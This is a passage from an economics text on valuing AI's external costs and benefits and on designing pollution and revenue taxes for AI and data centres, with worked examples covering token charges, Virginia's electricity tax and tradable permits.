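Adding the two measures of benefit together would count some benefits twice. Almost half the users in the 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more highly than other users did. Part of what they would lose by giving it up is output that GDP already includes.

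### The value that innovators do not keep

Some of AI's benefits reach people who neither make nor buy it. When an AI tool finds a security hole in curl, for example, curl's users benefit. Counting external costs but not these external benefits will make AI look worse than it is.

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) is the best-known evidence that innovators miss out on most of the value they create. Nordhaus estimated that they keep about 2.2% of it, based on estimates that they capture about 7% at first and that competitors then erode their profits by about 20% a year. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* uses the 2.2% figure to defend high profits. AI seems to fit the pattern. Collis puts US revenue from generative AI at about $7 billion in 2024, compared with $97 billion in consumer surplus, and profits must have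 been smaller than revenue.

Most of the other 98% goes to customers through better products and lower prices, so it is not an external benefit, but it still matters for taxes. Suppose a project costs $2 million, creates $100 million of value, earns its developer $2.2 million and does $300,000 of pollution damage. A $300,000 tax on its revenue would stop the project, and society would lose almost $98 million. With a tax on the pollution instead, the project would go ahead if the developer could get rid of the pollution for $50,000, but not if the developer had no way to reduce it. The usual answer is to tax the pollution and support the research separately, because exempting AI from pollution charges would reward dirty projects as much as clean ones.

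Nordhaus's figure is also an average over half a century of American innovation. A company that spends a billion dollars on a model almost identical to a rival's may earn most of its revenue by taking the rival's customers. It could then earn more than the value it adds, so it would need no support.

### Products people buy because others have them

The survey asked people about giving up AI while everyone else kept it. For some products, that question gives a badly misleading answer. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 US college students, who stood to receive real money for closing their accounts for four weeks:

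| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted if other students are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone on campus to quit | $24 | $6 |

The standard method would record a benefit of $55 for TikTok, yet the average user would pay for it not to exist. Many stay because they fear missing out. Each new user creates an external cost by making life slightly worse for people who aren't on the platform. The researchers also asked students about a maps app for comparison, and only 5% would prefer a world without it.

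AI in education is partly like TikTok and partly like maps. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) asked parents what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. At 80%, at least three-eighths of what parents would pay therefore depends on other children's use. Telling parents that unrestricted AI had lowered students' test scores in one trial did not reduce what they would pay, but it raised the share who would prefer that no students used AI from 44% to 57%.

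Reducing the $172 billion by the parents' three-eighths for all users would leave about $108 billion. That cut is probably too large, because school is unusually competitive and most adults in the survey used AI to look things up, which is closer to using a map. Only an experiment that offers to switch AI off for a whole group could show the right size of the cut.

### A large surplus can still hide waste

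Muller argues that the pollution damage from AI's electricity use is very small compared with AI's possible benefits. If AI raises GDP by 0.5%, about $154 billion, the damage equals 2.4% of that gain. Including all the other costs priced in the table raises the share to 6%. If AI has so far raised GDP by only 0.1%, these combined costs equal 30% of the gain.

The argument still holds for the priced costs, because even a much lower estimate of consumer surplus than $116 billion would exceed their total of $9.4 billion. The unpriced costs in the blank rows are harder to dismiss. They would have to total about $107 billion a year to cancel the rest of the 2025 surplus. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, which is nearly enough by itself, and nobody can show that the chance is much lower. A reader who is confident that the chance is much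 lower can conclude that AI's benefits in 2025 exceeded its costs.

That conclusion doesn't show whether AI companies should pollute less. Suppose a data centre provides services worth $500 million a year and costs $200 million a year to run. It also emits 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which does $57 million of damage at $190 a tonne, so society's net gain is $243 million. The company could avoid the first 100,000 tonnes for $30 a tonne by moving flexible work to hours when the grid is cleaner. Avoiding the next 100,000 would cost $120 a tonne, and the last 100,000 would cost $400 a tonne.

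| Tonnes avoided | Cost of avoiding them | Remaining damage | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $57 million | $243 million |
| 100,000 | $3 million | $38 million | $259 million |
| 200,000 | $15 million | $19 million | $266 million |
| 300,000 | $55 million | $0 | $245 million |

The data centre's total benefits exceed its total costs in every row, so checking that they do doesn't show which row is best. Avoiding 200,000 tonnes is best, and avoiding none wastes $23 million a year. The waste would be the same if the services were worth $5 billion instead of $500 million. With no charge for carbon, the company will choose the first row, because even the cheapest cut would cost it $3 million and earn it nothing.

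### Weighting losses by income

So far a dollar has counted the same whoever loses it. But $1,000 matters more to a cleaner than to a surgeon, and economists can allow for this by multiplying each loss by a weight:

weight = (reference income / income of the person who loses)^η

The exponent η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its importance as people get richer. At zero, every dollar counts equally. The US rulebook of 2023, since withdrawn, suggested 1.4. With that value and a reference income of $60,000, three made-up losses change places:

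| Loss | Amount | Income of those who lose | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' pay | $100 million | $120,000 | 0.38 | $38 million |
| Neighbours' quiet | $80 million | $60,000 | 1.00 | $80 million |
| Call centre workers' pay | $60 million | $30,000 | 2.64 | $158 million |

Weights also stop transfers from cancelling out. If higher electricity bills move $10 million from households with incomes of $40,000 to shareholders with incomes of $200,000, the weighted loss is about $16 million. An analyst using weights would therefore count PJM's capacity charges in the total instead of listing them separately as transfers.

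Weighting the actual costs by income would probably raise the carbon cost the most, because many of the people harmed live in poor countries. Someone with a quarter of the reference income gets a weight of about 7. If half of the $4.0 billion carbon cost falls on people at that income and the rest on people at the reference income, the weighted cost is $16 billion.

Muller values deaths from air pollution using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) for everyone. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, this has the same effect as applying income weights with an exponent of 1. Applying income weights as well would count the adjustment twice.

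Many economists would rather leave the weights out and let taxes and benefits deal with inequality, which they can often do more cheaply than a rule about data centres. This argument is good where the government actually compensates the losers. It is weaker for a laid-off call centre worker who gets nothing, and weaker still for a farmer abroad whom no US tax or benefit will reach. Because choosing η is an ethical judgement, an analyst should publish the unweighted costs and benefits first, with the weighted ones beside them.

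## Turning an estimate into a charge

The $9.4 billion total in the ledger cannot serve as a tax rate. A charge changes a company's behavior only if the company would pay less by doing less harm, so a fixed bill for last year's damage does not change its next decision. Economists therefore follow a targeting rule, which is to charge for the harm itself or, if nobody can measure it, for the closest measurable proxy. Faivre and Cen add that the company must be able to reduce whatever the government charges for.

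For pollution from grid power, the best target is the power plant's chimney. A charge on the plant's emissions would reach the data centre through the price of electricity, which would rise most where and when the plants are dirtiest. It would also reach a steel mill next door, whose electricity does the same harm. The other charges people have suggested for AI are further from the damage:

| Charge on | Discourages | Misses | How companies can avoid it |
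|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Dirty fuel and dirty hours | Noise, water use, lost jobs | Moving, or running unmonitored generators |
| Electricity | All power use | How clean the power is | Moving, or generating power on site if the law covers only the grid |
| Computing | Training and running models | Energy saved by better chips or cooling | Moving, or owning chips if the law covers only rented ones |
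| Tokens | Long prompts and answers | Training, and energy used per token | Running a model in-house, or redefining a token |
| Automated jobs | Replacing staff | Jobs that firms never create | Giving another reason for layoffs, or outsourcing first |

The last row is the tax from the layoff model, which is aimed at lost spending and does nothing about pollution.

### From a megawatt-hour to a million tokens

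Suppose a government charges for pollution by the token. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites estimates of 0.24 to 0.34 watt-hours for a chatbot query and, from a separate source, 750 tokens for the prompt and answer together. At the higher energy figure, a million tokens use about 0.45 kilowatt-hours. Muller's national average of $98 per megawatt-hour is 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the charge would be 0.45 × 9.8 = 4.4 cents per million tokens.

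Muller's figures for Oregon and Tennessee show what goes wrong:

| Data centre | Damage per million tokens | Token charge | Flat electricity charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 3.0 cents | 4.4 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Tennessee | 6.7 cents | 4.4 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Tennessee, with half the electricity per token | 3.3 cents | 4.4 cents | 2.2 cents |

The token charge is the same in every row, so it gives the company no reason to choose the cleaner grid or the better chips. The flat electricity charge gives it a reason to choose the better chips but not the cleaner grid. An emissions charge would match the damage in all three rows, and an electricity charge that varied by region would come close.

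A token charge is even less accurate for agents, because the system has already processed and stored most of the tokens in their requests. A charge on all 68,000 tokens in the median request to GitHub's coding agent comes to 0.30 cents, but the request does about 0.025 cents of damage if it uses 2.5 watt-hours, as in the earlier example. Charging for only the 5,000 new tokens would give 0.022 cents, which is close to the damage. The bill could therefore change more than tenfold depending on whether the law counts stored tokens. Governments have not settled such definitions. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026), and has the same doubt about tokens.

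### Taxes on data centre electricity

In the IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* (2024), Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin estimate that data centre electricity should be taxed at 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 5.2 cents if the tax also covers air pollution. They also estimate that the tax could raise as much as $18 billion a year. They would prefer a broad carbon price that many countries adopt together, and offer the electricity tax as a substitute until then.

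Hebous and Vernon-Lin's 5.2 cents is about half of Muller's 9.8. Most of the gap seems to come from the price of carbon. Hebous and Vernon-Lin say that holding warming to 2 degrees would take measures equivalent to a carbon price of $85 a tonne by 2030. At that price, Muller's figures for the emission rate and air pollution damage give about 5.4 cents.

Bornstein and Bedi object that a flat tax is unfair to data centres that use clean energy. The IMF article partly answers this by proposing credits for companies that contract for zero-emission power, though a company deserves the credit only if its contract adds clean power to the grid. *Cryptocarbon* (Hebous, 2023), an earlier paper on cryptocurrency mining, found that the right rate varies between countries because their sources of electricity differ.

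Virginia has adopted what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centre electricity. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. The tax also covers power that a site generates for itself, so operators can't avoid it by producing their own. But the rate is the same for solar and coal power, as Haner complains in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*. At $11 per megawatt-hour, the tax is also far too low as a charge for pollution, since the damage is $92 per megawatt-hour on Muller's figures for the state.

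Virginia's data centres will also pay for carbon through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, which requires power plants in a group of eastern states to buy permits for their emissions. *Assembly To Data Centers*, a post on Bacon's Rebellion, an opinion blog that opposes both charges, puts this cost at 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour from early 2027. If that is right, the two charges total about a quarter of the damage. Anyone setting a further pollution charge should subtract the permit cost first.

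The Virginia tax has an odder flaw, which is that it caps the industry's total bill. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches that limit when the industry uses about 55 terawatt-hours, and using more electricity doesn't raise the total bill. An operator that expands pays a larger share of the fixed bill, which lowers its competitors' share.

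The state Senate had proposed a fee tied more closely to one of the harms. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes a charge of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on diesel generators, depending on their capacity and emission standards. If emission standards alone moved a 2,000-kilowatt generator from the top rate to the bottom one, the owner would save $20,000. That would encourage cleaner generators, but because the fee is based on capacity, an owner would pay the same whether a generator ran ten hours a year or a thousand.

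A bill in Congress from Representative Andrea Salinas, similar to Virginia's proposal, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

### Taxes meant to replace lost revenue

Other proposals have a different purpose. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how governments could pay their bills if AI did most of the work, and leave the correction of external costs to others. In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of national output, is

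L / (1 + εL)

where L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to their pay after tax. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. Governments would then have to tax something else, and Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption.

They accept a token tax as one form of consumption tax, but only on final use by consumers. Suppose an accounting firm can prepare a client's tax return with $100 of tokens or $102 of other software. A 3% token tax would raise the cost of the tokens to $103, so the firm would choose the other software and society would spend $2 more on the same return. They reject taxes on computing for now because these would discourage investment in the same way.

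A tax meant to correct pollution should include business use, unlike one meant to raise revenue, since a firm's tokens do as much damage as a household's. The two aims also conflict over time, because a corrective tax works by shrinking the activity it taxes, while a treasury needs lasting revenue. A politician who promises both from one token tax will have to compromise on at least one.

The main token tax before Congress is of this mixed kind. Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced in August 2026, would tax a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The rates would rise with unemployment above 5%. In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the larger sum stops companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. If a company used a model that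 anyone can download, it would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

The 2% charge equals the 4.4 cents of pollution damage only for tokens that sell at $2.20 per million. The bill is meant to address job losses rather than pollution, but it would charge the same rate for tokens that help a nurse write notes as for tokens that replace a clerk. The rate would also rise in a recession that AI did not cause.

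Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. A one-time tax on ownership does not raise the price of the next prompt or data centre, so it redistributes wealth without correcting for external costs. Senator Ron Wyden has drafted a tax on data centre operators' gross receipts and would make helping displaced workers a priority for the revenue. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

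Economists at several think tanks would tax AI's profits through the ordinary tax system instead. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, warn that a specific AI tax "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". Their warning is a good argument against a special tax to raise revenue, but not against a pollution charge, because a tax on profits takes the same share from clean and dirty companies.

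### When a limit works better than a price

A government can also set the quantity and let companies work out the cost. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when this is wiser than setting a charge. Suppose officials want data centres to cut something harmful. They expect the first unit of cuts to cost $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100 for the hundredth. Cutting the hundredth unit is also worth $100 to everyone else. Officials can charge $100 a unit or order a cut of 100 units. Then every unit turns out to cost $20 more to cut than expected.

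Under the charge, companies cut only 80 units, because the next would cost them more than $100. Under the order, they cut 100 and pay $120 for the last. The waste, compared with the best choice at the true costs, depends on how quickly the harm grows:

| Value of each unit cut | Waste with the charge | Waste with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $100 | $0 | $200 |
| $4 more for each unit that companies fall short of 100 | $640 | $40 |

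Carbon dioxide is like the first row, because one more tonne from a data centre does about the same harm whatever the others emit that year. A grid close to a blackout is like the second, because each missing megawatt is more dangerous than the last. In general, a charge beats a limit by

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of officials' error about costs, c is how fast the cost of cutting rises, and b is how fast the value of cutting falls as companies cut more. A negative answer favours the limit. A charge on carbon and a firm rule that data centres switch off in a power shortage are therefore consistent with each other.

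Tradable permits combine a limit with a market, so that whoever can cut most cheaply does the cutting. Bornstein and Bedi propose them for AI. A regulator would hand out free allowances for the power companies use to run models, but not to train them, because they fear that a limit on training would damage research. Each company would receive

allowances = computing done × benchmark power per operation × assistance factor

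Free allowances are meant to keep companies from moving abroad. An efficient company could sell the allowances it did not need, and officials could raise the assistance factor for companies with clean energy.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less computing under this system. In one case of their model, with computing and permits each costing 0.01 per unit, a company's computing falls from 10 units to 7.1. But the proof holds the company's allowances fixed, while the formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. If allowances grew in proportion to computing, a company that used 20% less power per operation than the benchmark would increase its computing to 11.5 units, because each extra operation would bring it spare allowances to sell. The scheme works as a tradable efficiency standard, so total power use could keep rising. A cap on power plants' emissions,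 like the one Virginia's plants face, targets the harm more directly and limits total emissions.

Sometimes a technical standard is best. Nobody publishes hourly emissions from the Southaven turbines, so an emissions charge there would first require monitors. A rule requiring selective catalytic reduction on every new turbine near homes would require only an inspector to check that the equipment is installed and running. Over 30 years, the equipment avoids about $1.50 of damage for each dollar it costs. But the rule gives the owner no reason to run a turbine for fewer hours, and it would be wasteful for a turbine that rarely runs.

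### Will companies move, and other objections

The Cato Institute's Scott Lincicome argues that if the United States blocks data centres, the industry will build them overseas. Taxes could also push data centres abroad, but small ones add little to the cost of AI. Bornstein and Bedi value an advanced Nvidia chip at $30,000. If it draws a kilowatt all year, including its share of cooling, Virginia's tax adds $96 a year and the IMF article's 5.2 cents adds $456. These amounts could still decide which of two similar sites a company chooses. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, technology companies had long defended their tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave, but the threat weakened as other states considered their own restrictions.

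When a company moves work to avoid a pollution charge, damage can fall or rise depending on where the work goes. A move from Tennessee to Oregon is what the charge is meant to encourage. But if the company moves 100,000 megawatt-hours of work from a site that does $60 of damage per megawatt-hour to an untaxed one that does $150, damage rises by $9 million. Taxing AI services where the customers live would prevent this, and Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already collect tax on digital services that way. Such a tax is the hardest to escape, but it is also one of the least closely tied to the harm.

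Even a rough charge can bring most of the benefit of an exact one, although critics also object that the damage is too uncertain to tax. Charging nothing amounts to an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong. If companies change their electricity use in proportion to the charge, the waste grows with the square of the gap between the charge and the true damage. Muller's estimate of average damage is $98 per megawatt-hour at a carbon cost of $190 a tonne and $39 at $50 a tonne. A charge of $52, the IMF article's rate, would remove 78% of the waste if the true damage is $98 and 89% if it is $39. A charge more than double the true damage would create more waste than no charge.

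The best charge also depends on existing taxes. A pollution charge raises prices, which reduces what wages can buy and so discourages work further when income is already taxed. In 1994, Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij showed that, under standard assumptions, the best charge is the damage divided by the cost to society of raising a dollar of tax. If that cost is $1.30, the best charge for $98 of damage is about $75.

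Tax breaks have the opposite effect to a charge. US companies can immediately deduct the full cost of data centre equipment from taxable income, which Wyden and Senator Mark Warner want to stop. The Tax Foundation replies that ending this for data centres alone would treat one kind of investment worse than others and drive some of it overseas. Subsidies that only data centres receive are harder to defend. Virginia's sales tax exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the most the state can keep from its new tax. Lincicome would start by removing all the subsidies, which has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of the damage.

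External benefits, such as security fixes for open-source software, call for separate payments, not a lower charge on pollution.

### Who should get the money

A corrective charge works regardless of who receives the revenue, and paying the victims can increase the harm. If a town paid people for each night of generator noise, fewer would install double glazing and more would move in next door. Compensation should therefore not depend on anything the recipient can still change. House prices near large data centres fall mainly when companies announce the projects, so the payment should go to whoever owned the home at that time, since later buyers have already paid less.

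Fairness is a good reason to compensate people whose losses are large and easy to identify, such as neighbours and laid-off workers. Compensating people for air pollution is much harder, because nobody can tell which deaths a data centre caused, and many of them occur in other states. Virginia's share of the revenue goes into its general fund, which doesn't help people in West Virginia who breathe the exhaust. A federal charge could send money across state borders, but the possible uses Salinas lists for hers (public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure) have little to do with who was harmed, though they may be worth paying for.

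Tying the revenue to a popular programme could also give the state a stake in seeing more data centres built. Yancey (2026) warns of this in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, which reports that Virginia's new tax is helping to reduce premiums for 200,000 people. The programme would then lose money whenever the tax reduced electricity use. It is safer to compensate the people who can be identified and use the rest to lower other taxes. If those taxes cost society $1.30 for each dollar they raise, each dollar used to lower them would save society another 30 cents.
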